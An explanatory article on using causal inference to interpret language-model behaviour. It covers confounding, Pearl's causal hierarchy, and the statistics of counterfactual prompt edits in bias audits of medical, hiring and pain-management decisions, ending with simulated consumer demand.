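# Causal inference and extreme value theory for explaining the behaviour of large AI models

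## Why cause and effect are hard to read from a model's behaviour

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing would affect another. Extreme value theory is the branch that studies the largest and rarest values a quantity takes. Both are relevant to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. People want to know why a model gave a certain answer or refused a request, and how often it will do something that it almost never does in a test.

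Researchers often base causal claims about a model on changing one detail of its input and checking whether the answer changes. For example, a researcher gives the model a written description of a patient and a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. She then replaces "male" with "female", changes the pronouns to match, and asks again. If the answer changes, she concludes that the patient's sex caused the new diagnosis. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran this test on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and the answer changed for a fair share of patients. But it changed nearly as often when they reworded a sentence and left the patient's sex alone. So the researcher's conclusion may be true of some patients, but her test doesn't support it. The vocabulary that statisticians developed for studying drugs and surgery helps explain why.

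### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is what would happen to one unit, such as a patient or a prompt, under one treatment, whether or not the unit receives that treatment. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce the idea with a patient called Zeus, who gets a heart transplant and dies five days later. Without the transplant he would have lived. His outcome is $Y(1)$ with the transplant and $Y(0)$ without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. Then $Y(1) = 1$ and $Y(0) = 0$, so the effect of the transplant on Zeus is $Y(1) - Y(0) = 1$.

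No doctor can compute that number from data, because Zeus either gets the heart or he doesn't. Investigators therefore usually aim at the average treatment effect over a stated population:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

where $E$ stands for the mean. The right-hand side is what makes this practical. One group of patients can supply the first mean and a different group the second, so nobody has to see both outcomes for the same person.

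The restriction is much weaker for a language model, because the researcher can submit the male and female versions of a vignette to identical copies of the model and record both outcomes. Models usually draw their answers at random from a distribution, so the same prompt may get different answers on different tries. The framework can handle this randomness. Hernán and Robins also consider a Zeus who has a 90% chance of dying with the transplant and a 10% chance without it, and a prompt can likewise have one probability of a given answer before an edit and another after it.

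### An association that points the wrong way

Much of the evidence about models in use comes from logs, where nobody assigned the treatment at random. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) takes as an example a router, a component that sends each query to one of several models so as to balance quality against cost. Suppose that a router chooses between a large model and a small one, and that its log looks like this (the numbers are invented):

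| | Large model, correct answers | Small model, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard queries | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Easy queries | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| All queries | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

The small model looks better overall by 15 percentage points, but the large model does better on both hard and easy queries. This happens because the router sent most of the hard queries to the large model. Difficulty affects both which model gets a query and whether the answer is right. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that failing to control for such a common cause produces confounding, which other disciplines call omitted variable bias or endogeneity.

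The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two readings of the table. $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{large})$ is the share of correct answers among the queries that went to the large model, 0.67. $P(\text{correct} \mid do(\text{large}))$ is the share that would be correct if every query went to the large model. Half of the queries are hard, so this second share is $0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.775$. The same calculation for the small model gives 0.70. The average effect of using the large model is therefore a gain of 7.5 percentage points, whereas the raw log shows a loss of 15.

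This calculation is an instance of a general formula, which VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, state for a treatment $A$ and a set of background variables $S$:

$$E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)] = \sum_s \{E[Y \mid A=1, s] - E[Y \mid A=0, s]\}\,P(s)$$

The formula holds if, among units with the same value of $S$, the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. This condition, written $Y(a) \perp A \mid S$, formally defines "no confounding given $S$". Statisticians used to count any variable associated with both treatment and outcome as a confounder. VanderWeele and Shpitser explain that they gave up this definition because adjusting for such a variable can create bias. If the router had also used another property of the queries that the log left out, and that property affected the answers, the formula would give a wrong number and we couldn't detect the error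 from the table.

If the choice of model is randomised, by replacing the router with a coin toss, it no longer depends on the query's difficulty or on anything else about the query, recorded or not. The difference between the two models' success rates then estimates the average effect of that choice on success.

Reversals like this one also occur in real data. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses a well-known comparison of two kinds of kidney-stone surgery. The first kind succeeded in 83% of cases and the second in 78%, but the second had the higher success rate once the stones were separated by size. Stone size was strongly associated with the choice of surgery, and it mattered more for success than the surgery did.

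Splitting the table is not always right. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives stylised figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley, in which 84% of men and 78% of women get in overall, although women do better in each of two faculties (97% against 91%, and 33% against 20%). The arithmetic is the same as in the router example, but the causal structure is different. A faculty can't influence an applicant's sex, but sex may well influence which faculty a person applies to, which makes faculty a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces some of its effect. Splitting by faculty discards that part of the effect. The split table is therefore the right one for studying how a faculty treats its applicants, but the pooled table is needed to measure the whole effect of sex on admission. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* (Arah, 2008) argues more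 generally that choosing between the two tables is a causal decision, for which statistical criteria are a poor guide.

### Three levels of causal claim

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to refusal, where a model declines to do what a user asks. Each layer of the model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Here $h$ denotes the activations at some layer, and $y = 1$ if the model refuses.

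At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records which ones the model refuses, and checks whether $h$ predicts refusal ($p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$). If it does, she can conclude that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal. Some earlier layer might represent another concept, such as the topic being dangerous, that influences both $h$ and the refusal. This would be the same kind of confounding as with the router, but inside the network.

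To reach the level of intervention, she has to overwrite $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, let the rest of the computation run, and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. If they differ, changing these activations changes how often the model refuses the prompts she tried. Other parts of the network may be able to produce refusals just as well, and the result may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

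A counterfactual question concerns a single event, such as whether a model that gave a harmful answer to a jailbreak $x_0$ would have refused if its activations had been $\tilde{h}$. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which typically look forward to what a change would do, from counterfactual ones, which look back at something that has already happened. Averages don't answer counterfactual questions, because an intervention that raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60% over a thousand prompts may have made no difference to $x_0$. The experimenter can run $x_0$ again with altered activations, but Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They also note that someone must specify which other variables stay fixed.

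Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at a higher level, but published work often fails to keep the levels separate. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half could be read as going beyond what the method had shown. They inferred each claim's level from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use out of habit, so the figure counts possible overstatements.

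### What exactly a study measures

"Sex changed the diagnosis" could be a claim at any of the three levels, and even as an interventional claim it could refer to many quantities. The estimand is the exact quantity that researchers want to estimate. For the medical test, it might be the mean change, over a named set of vignettes, in the probability that the model picks the original diagnosis when each male word is replaced with its female counterpart. An estimator is a procedure that approximates the estimand from data, such as asking each version twenty times and subtracting the proportions of answers that pick the original diagnosis. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the data to determine the estimand.

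The distinction matters because a failure of identification, unlike a noisy estimator, can't be fixed with more data. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* describes a hypothetical team that scores answers using only a language model that favours long answers, with no human ratings to check the scores against. If the team adopts a new prompt template and the answers get longer, the scores will rise whether or not the answers have improved. Collecting more scores will make the team's estimate of the improvement more precise, but the estimate will still be biased by length.

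The three standard identification assumptions are exchangeability, positivity and consistency. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* observes that well-run randomised trials typically satisfy them and that studies without random assignment do not. Exchangeability is the absence of confounding. Positivity requires that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving each treatment. If the router had never sent a hard query to the small model, one cell of the table would be empty and no formula could fill it. Consistency requires that a unit that receives treatment $a$ shows the outcome $Y(a)$. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* adds to consistency the requirement that one unit's treatment does not affect other units' outcomes. Separate conversations with an unchanging model meet that requirement, but agents that share a memory or send each other messages may violate it.

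Consistency looks like bookkeeping, and it is where experiments on prompts get into trouble.

### Why control over the model is not enough

A randomised edit to a language model's prompt or activations is unconfounded in the strict sense. A researcher can toss a coin to decide whether to make the edit, whereas a hospital cannot assign a patient's sex that way. Nothing that affects the output also affects the coin, so the edit and the output have no common cause. The output under a given edit, $Y(a)$, is therefore independent of which edit was made, $A$, and $Y(a) \perp A$ holds without adjustment for anything.

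The difficulty is in defining the edit. Hernán and Robins suppose that Zeus would survive a transplant if the surgeon were Asclepios but die if it were Hygieia. The effect of a transplant on Zeus then has no single value until someone names the surgeon. It would have one under treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption that all versions of a treatment lead to the same outcome, so that $Y(a, v) = Y(a, v')$ for any two versions $v$ and $v'$ of treatment $a$. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that if this assumption fails, the investigator is comparing different treatments under one label. In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele call treatments with many possible implementations "compound treatments" and give "prevention of obesity" as their example.

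Changing a patient's sex in a prompt, like preventing obesity, can be done in several ways. The researcher can change the word "male", the pronouns, a first name, or "Mr" to "Ms". Each edit replaces different tokens (the pieces of text that a model takes in) and changes something besides sex; a first name, for example, may also suggest an age or a country. Yang and colleagues note that the edit is well defined as a change to a string of text, but the resulting shift in how the model interprets the prompt is not, because vocabulary, syntax and token statistics all change along with the patient's sex. Randomising the edit doesn't separate these changes, because they are always assigned together. The experiment therefore gives a sound estimate of the effect of that particular edit, which the researcher would be wrong to report as the effect of sex.

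VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"*, calls an intervention well defined if every unit has one outcome, or one distribution of outcomes, under it. "Replace these six words in this vignette" meets this definition, because a fixed model with fixed settings has one distribution of answers to the resulting text. "Make the patient female" does not meet it if two wordings yield different distributions. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, add the requirement that the outcome that arises naturally must equal the outcome that arises from intervention. A doctor's notes about a woman may differ in many ways from a man's notes with the words swapped, so an effect measured on swapped notes may not carry over to real ones.

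In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Pearl argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals rather than an assumption, and that it needs no alteration even when different versions of a treatment have side effects. This dispute is about where the difficulty belongs in the theory, and whoever is right, a person who reports that sex changed the diagnosis still has to say what changed in the prompt. Edits to a model's internals raise the same problem. Joshi and colleagues note that a direction in the activations that reliably produces refusals may combine several concepts.

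Much writing on AI models calls all of this confounding, using the word loosely for anything else that might account for a result. Yang and colleagues describe a model's sensitivity to any rewording as "a confounding factor", and Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, uses "confounds" for artefacts of prompts, parameters and model versions. One of Lin's examples is a study that reported human-like moral preferences in GPT models. Many of these preferences reversed when other researchers later changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This is a serious problem for the study, but it isn't confounding in the strict sense, which requires a common cause of treatment and outcome. The labels didn't influence which dilemmas the researchers posed. Researchers can deal with a common cause by randomising, or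 by measuring it and adjusting for it, but neither step will separate two things that always change together. To separate them, a researcher needs edits that change one without the other.

Comparisons between released models reintroduce strict confounding, because model size isn't assigned at random. A developer chooses size, training data and safety training together, and the developer's budget can influence both how large a model is and how often it refuses. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) varied size within families of open models and kept the other details of architecture and training as similar as possible. But in the OLMo family, the 1-billion-parameter model had trained on 3 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion, so a difference between them could reflect size, data or both. The study also tested the larger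 OLMo model at ten points in its training. This holds size and architecture fixed, but everything else that changes during training still changes along with the amount of data.

### What an average leaves out

An average effect can be perfectly identified and still not reveal the failures that people most want to know about. Hernán and Robins describe Zeus's family of twenty, in which ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if nobody did. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Rare outcomes are a harder case. Hernán and Robins also imagine a treatment that raises the risk of a disease from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, which triples the risk but moves the average by only 0.000002. Suppose a new system prompt did the same to the rate of some dangerous answer. A test with 10,000 queries under each prompt, old and new,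 would produce no dangerous answers about 96% of the time, while a service that handles 100 million queries a day would go from roughly 100 such answers a day to 300. Causal inference can define an effect on the variance, the median or any other feature of a distribution, including the probability of its worst values, but a test of ordinary size contains hardly any of those values. Extreme value theory offers ways to extrapolate from the bad outcomes that a test recorded to worse ones that it didn't, but these require assumptions about the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that holds the rarest and most extreme values.

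## Changing one thing in a prompt and testing whether it mattered

A counterfactual edit changes one factor in a prompt, such as the sex of a patient in a vignette. Despite the name, tests that use these edits support claims at Pearl's level of intervention, because they measure the edit's effect across a set of prompts. Researchers use them to look for demographic bias, simulate survey subjects, and check whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a hint they inserted.

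The practice comes from software testing. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) traces it to CheckList, a method that replaces names or places in fixed templates to expose a model's failures. Contrast sets, which appeared around 2020, are test items that experts have edited slightly so that the correct answer changes. Counterfactually augmented data adds such edited pairs to the training set, to discourage a model from relying on features that stay the same when the answer changes. In a bias audit, the correct answer stays the same after the edit, so a systematic change in the model's answer is a fault.

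In a sound test, the researcher names the factor, writes several wordings of the edit, chooses a baseline edit of matched length, samples several responses to each prompt, chooses a measure, and tests the targeted edit against the baseline.

### From a factor to a set of edits

The factor has to be narrow enough to edit, such as the sex stated in a clinical vignette. To call a change in the answer a fault, a researcher also needs cases in which the factor should make no difference. For their test on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Yang and colleagues dropped the questions in which the patient's sex was clinically relevant and those that didn't ask for a diagnosis, which left 919 questions.

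She then writes the edit in several ways, because different wordings of the same change can have different effects (a failure of treatment variation irrelevance). Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They built 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice and signalled the user's race by a first name, an explicit label, a sample of earlier conversation, or a translation into African American Vernacular English. For each kind of cue, they recorded how far the answer to each request shifted from the answer without a cue. Three different lists of names produced almost the same pattern of shifts, with correlations of about 0.99, but the shifts caused by dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with those caused by the other cues.

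The pattern stayed nearly identical (a correlation of 0.98) when the race changed but the kind of cue did not, while the correlation fell to 0.66 when the kind of cue changed but the race did not. An experiment with a single cue may therefore measure the effect of the cue more than the effect of race. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users in tests with some cues and to disfavour them in tests with others.

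The researcher also needs a baseline edit, because even an irrelevant edit can change the answer. Lin cites differences of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompt formats that ought to be interchangeable. Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase as the baseline and match it to the targeted edit by the share of tokens changed. The match matters because when they raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of cases in which one model's answer to a triage question flipped rose from 6% to 14%. To produce the matching paraphrases, they had GPT-5.2 rewrite each vignette up to 50 times and told it after each attempt what share of tokens it had changed. In one vignette of 58 tokens, swapping the patient's sex changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

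### Sampling the answers and measuring the change

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt with probability 0.95. Two runs of the unedited prompt will disagree $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of the time. The researcher therefore runs each prompt several times to estimate this noise floor and reports it beside her result.

The rate at which a model's answers change after an edit can be compared with the rate for an unchanged prompt only if both sets of pairs treat the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws) in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to judge a patient's pain and choose a treatment, varying only the patient's race and sex. When they ran an unchanged prompt on Ministral 3 with two different seeds, its decision on strong opioids differed in 17.1% of pairs. When they changed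 the patient's identity but kept the seed, the decision differed in only 7.6% of pairs, which would suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent. When they changed both the identity and the seed, it differed in 18.8%, close to the rate for the unchanged prompt.

Collecting more answers per case doesn't make up for having too few cases. Part of this study used six vignettes. A test that considers only the possible signs of the six shifts has $2^6 = 64$ patterns to compare. Even if all six shifts are in the same direction, its two-sided p-value can't fall below $2/64 = 0.031$, however many answers the researcher collects. That is too large to remain significant after correction for the study's seven comparisons between patients.

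The researcher also has to choose a measure of change. The simplest is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the whole distribution of answers before the edit, $P$, with the distribution after it, $Q$, by way of their average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

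where $k$ runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For a yes/no question she can also use the change in the log-odds of "yes", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has a sign. These are the values for three shifts in the probability of "yes", if the model's answer is whichever option is more probable:

| Probability of "yes" | Flip? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
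|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |

The flip rate misses the move from 0.95 to 0.85 because "yes" is still the more likely answer, even though the edit tripled the probability of "no". It counts the much smaller move in the last row because that move crosses 0.5. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

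The JSD gives the first two rows the same value, so it can't distinguish a consistent bias from scatter. A signed regression coefficient can. Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds after the sex swap minus the log-odds after the baseline edit for case $i$, and let $d_i$ be $+1$ if the swap made the person female and $-1$ if it made the person male. The model is

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and the least-squares estimate of $\beta$ is the mean of $d_i\Delta_i$. If one swap to female lowers the log-odds by 0.6 and one swap to male raises them by 0.4, the estimate is $(-0.6 - 0.4)/2 = -0.5$. Shifts in random directions cancel out in this average, whereas in the JSD they add up.

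Both the JSD and the log-odds need the model's probabilities for each answer, which aren't available for many commercial models. A researcher can estimate them less precisely from repeated samples. She should also check that the outcome can change. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the vignette, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Those models' answers couldn't differ between patients, so Young and Matthews removed the rating.

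### The result on 919 vignettes

In the last step, Yang and colleagues compare the effects of the sex swap and the paraphrase. For the JSD, they subtract each vignette's divergence under the paraphrase from its divergence under the sex swap and test whether the mean difference is above zero. For flip rates, they use a bootstrap, redrawing the set of vignettes with replacement thousands of times. The p-value is the share of redrawn sets in which the swap produced no more flips than the paraphrase.

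The study tested two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The 8-billion-parameter model changed its diagnosis in 14.9% of the 919 vignettes after a sex swap and in 14.1% after a paraphrase, about 137 and 130 vignettes (p = 0.272). The mean JSD was also nearly equal, at 0.101 and 0.096. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its diagnosis less often after both edits, but it did so more after the sex swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%, p = 0.038). Its JSD was also higher after the swap (p = 0.016). These p-values aren't small for a study that ran four such tests, but they are a reason not to conclude that the patient's sex made no difference to these models.

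Even for the smaller model that conclusion would go too far. Treating the two flip rates as independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.149 \times 0.851}{919} + \frac{0.141 \times 0.859}{919}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval around the observed difference of 0.8 points runs from about −2.4 to 4.0. The data are compatible with no excess at all, and also with an excess of 4 points, which would be more than a quarter of the baseline rate. The rates aren't really independent, because the same vignettes produced both. The published p-value implies a standard error nearer 1.3 points, which brings the upper limit down to a little over 3.

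### What a non-significant result leaves open

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes the usual mistake of reporting a large p-value as evidence of no difference, when it means only that the study lacks evidence of a difference. A real effect also gives a large p-value if the study has too few cases. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population.

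A researcher can, however, show that any effect is smaller than some amount. She first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest effect that would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the true difference is $-\delta$ or lower, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is $+\delta$ or higher. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she can call the difference equivalent to zero within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

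For the 919 vignettes, with independent rates, the 90% interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.5 points. The difference would pass with a margin of 4 points and fail with a margin of 2. To have an 80% chance of passing at 2 points if the true difference is zero, the study would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.248}{0.02^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

vignettes, where 0.248 is the sum of the two variances $p(1-p)$. Because the verdict depends so much on the margin, the researcher has to fix it before she sees the data.

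Young and Matthews ran equivalence tests on 50 clinician-written cases from the Q-Pain dataset. They compared seven kinds of patient with a White man across 17 combinations of model and settings, once with race and sex stated and once with a name suggesting them. For pain ratings, they allowed a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and all 238 differences fell within it. That margin is generous because it is half of a clinically important change measured in earlier research within patients with chronic pain. But 237 of the differences also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point, which is good evidence that these models rated the patients' pain alike.

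The evidence on opioids is weaker. Of the 238 differences in how often the model offered an opioid, 229 passed with a margin of 10 percentage points, but only 170 passed with a margin of 5. In 9 of the 17 combinations, the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for it to offer one to another patient more often. In the smaller study's six vignettes, differences of about 20 points remained possible. Young and Matthews therefore report that they detected no difference in opioid decisions, but they don't claim that the decisions were equal.

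A published effect can also serve as the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to assess job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models rated Black applicants 0.090 points higher on average and ranked Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower. In the new data, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 rating points, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This was not significant after correction for the study's 36 comparisons, and the equivalence test put it below 0.084. A small advantage may well exist, but it is probably smaller than the earlier study found. For rankings, the study ruled out a penalty of the published size in hiring. In lending and triage, it could detect only effects larger than 0.132 and 0.232 positions respectively, so it couldn't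 determine whether a penalty of 0.067 exists there.

A positive control also guards against reading too much into a null result. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but when the planted disparity was 0.10, the interval included zero. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's sex and asked models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for another, far more often than after a paraphrase. This shows that their test can detect a huge effect, which is much easier than detecting the modest effects in dispute.

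### The baseline as a control group

Choosing a baseline edit is like choosing whether the control group in a drug trial gets nothing, a sugar pill or an older drug. The choice determines which effect is estimated. Running the same prompt again controls for random sampling, while a matched paraphrase also controls for the model's sensitivity to wording.

Yang and colleagues compared several controls on MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 clinical vignettes. Its creators had reported in 2025 that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than human experts. The reanalysis used four edits: swapping the gender terms, removing them, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three questions about each patient: whether they could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources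 such as lab tests. With five measures of change, this gave $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 120$ tests against a matched paraphrase, of which only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, whose answers about managing at home flipped 17 percentage points more often after this edit than after a paraphrase.

Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model. The original claim about gender is therefore no longer supported, but the new result doesn't show that gender has no effect. With 100 vignettes and flip rates near 10%, the standard error of a difference is about 4 points if the rates are independent, so an excess of 8 points could go undetected.

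The results for the same edits depended on the control. When the control was repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect, but 12 of those 14 effects did not exceed the effect of the paraphrase. The two analyses also used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues also tried adding a fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." With this control, the excess flips from colourful language on the home-care question rose from 17 to 26 points for the smaller model and from 2 to 10 for the larger one. The fixed sentence was too mild a control, because colourful language typically changed about half the tokens in a vignette, far more than one added sentence does.

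Paraphrases also have weaknesses. In clinical text, a new wording can change how reliable the patient sounds or which illness seems likely. The paraphrase then affects the diagnosis itself, so the targeted edit needs a larger effect to stand out. Paraphrases are also hard to match to heavy edits. Where the targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, the paraphrase came within half a percentage point of the target amount of change in only 43 of 196 cases, and in the rest it changed too little. This may have exaggerated the one effect that survived, that of colourful language, although half of the paraphrases for that edit reached at least 97% of their target.

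A test can also miss a bias if it measures the size of a shift but not its direction. DiscrimEval is a set of 70 yes/no decisions about people, such as a model might make for a lender or an employer. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase on either model. Those tests compared only the size of the shifts. If describing the person as Black raised the log-odds by one unit in every scenario, and paraphrases raised them by one unit in half the scenarios and lowered them by one unit in the other half, the two edits would look equally strong, although only the first would be a bias. The result therefore doesn't rule out a consistent racial effect, and a test on the signed shifts would be more informative. Equal flip rates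 on the 919 vignettes could also hide a consistent effect, since swaps to female might push diagnoses towards one kind of illness while paraphrases change them in no consistent direction.

Yang and colleagues used a signed test on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gendered words, and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. Describing a person as female rather than male lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. But the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so few biographies were close enough to the boundary for this shift to change the answer. The larger model's answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller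 model's excess in flips was no longer significant (p = 0.093), while its regression coefficient was still about −0.55 and highly significant. The bias is therefore real and consistent but hardly ever changed the answer to this question, though it might do so for less clear-cut biographies.

The reanalysis of Q-Pain is harder to interpret. Q-Pain found in 2021 that the early language model GPT-2 denied pain treatment more readily to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the 28 comparisons between groups and found 5 significant differences. In 4 of the 5, a paraphrase of matched length also had a significant effect, which they take as a reason to doubt that race was responsible. But two significant effects can differ greatly in size or direction, and this comparison didn't test whether these did. A signed regression did test this for Asian and White men, and the result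 depended on the control. Asian men had a significant disadvantage relative to the fixed sentence (p < 0.001) but not relative to the paraphrase (p = 0.427).

### When the edit is a name

Many audits change only a person's name, following a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), the two reported in 2004 that fictitious résumés with different racially suggestive names drew substantially different numbers of callbacks. A name is a natural cue because real documents contain names far more often than statements of race. But changing a name is clearly a compound treatment, because a name can suggest social class, regional origin and when a family immigrated, as well as race (*Fairness Is Not Enough*, 2025). *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024)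 adds religion, nationality and age.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what models infer from the names in their audit. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social class they inferred varied with race. A model that penalised signs of poverty and ignored race would therefore produce the same result in this audit as one that penalised race. Choosing names from different classes within each race only partly solves the problem. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites evidence that people associate the names highly educated mothers commonly give their children less strongly with a race, so changing the class also changes how clearly the name signals race.

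Individual names can also affect the result. In the study by Young and Matthews, the model Gemma 3 rated the pain of patients with Hispanic women's names 0.12 points higher than that of patients with White men's names, and every other group also scored above the White men. The study used two names for White men, and the other groups averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. Nearly all of the apparent difference between groups therefore came from the name Greg Baker, and an auditor who used it as the only White man's name would have attributed the difference to race or sex.

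The expected range of random draws grows with the number of draws, so a noise floor for more than two groups has to account for the number of groups. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the gap between the highest and lowest average scores of six groups by the gap between two runs of the same prompt. They read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.53 standard deviations, and the range of two averages 1.13, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the model treated all six groups identically. They corrected the error by comparing ranges over the same number of draws.

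The applications being compared also have to match. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring audit with reworded instructions, and Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. But in that subset, the Black names were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. Application quality was associated with race and also affected the score. The router's log had a similar problem, because difficult queries had gone mostly to the large model. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared scores on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

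## What the model infers from a changed prompt

A prompt describes only part of a situation, and a model's answer also depends on what it assumes about the rest. Changing a name can change the social class that the model assumes. Similarly, changing a number can change what the model assumes about circumstances the prompt leaves out, even if every other word stays the same.

### Simulated shoppers

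Some firms now use language models in place of consumers in market research. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this practice on a popular product from each of 40 grocery categories, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola regularly priced at $8.26. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it would buy each product at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and repeated the question 50 times at each price. They also asked similar questions of 991 Americans, who saw each product at a randomly chosen price.

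As the price rose, fewer real people bought, but the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, making their demand curve an upside-down U. The curve kept its shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, so the shape is not just a result of free groceries probably being rare in the training data.

To see what else changed with the price, they had the model fill in blanks in the description of the shop for the price the customer paid last time, the price of a competing brand, and the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the stated price. These associations are plausible in a real shop, where a high price for one brand often means high prices for the others. But an experiment on price is supposed to hold these other factors constant.

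Some invented numbers show how this could distort the curve. Suppose that an extra dollar on the price of cola lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, and an extra dollar on the rival brand raises it by 8. If the model assumes that the rival's price goes up by 75 cents for every dollar on the cola, the simulated response to an extra dollar is

$$-10 + 0.75 \times 8 = -4$$

percentage points. The researcher would conclude that shoppers are less than half as sensitive to price as they really are. With stronger assumptions about the rival, the sum turns positive and demand appears to rise with price. This may be what happened at the low end of Gui and Toubia's curve, although a model's answer to a question about the rival's price needn't match what it assumes when nobody asks.

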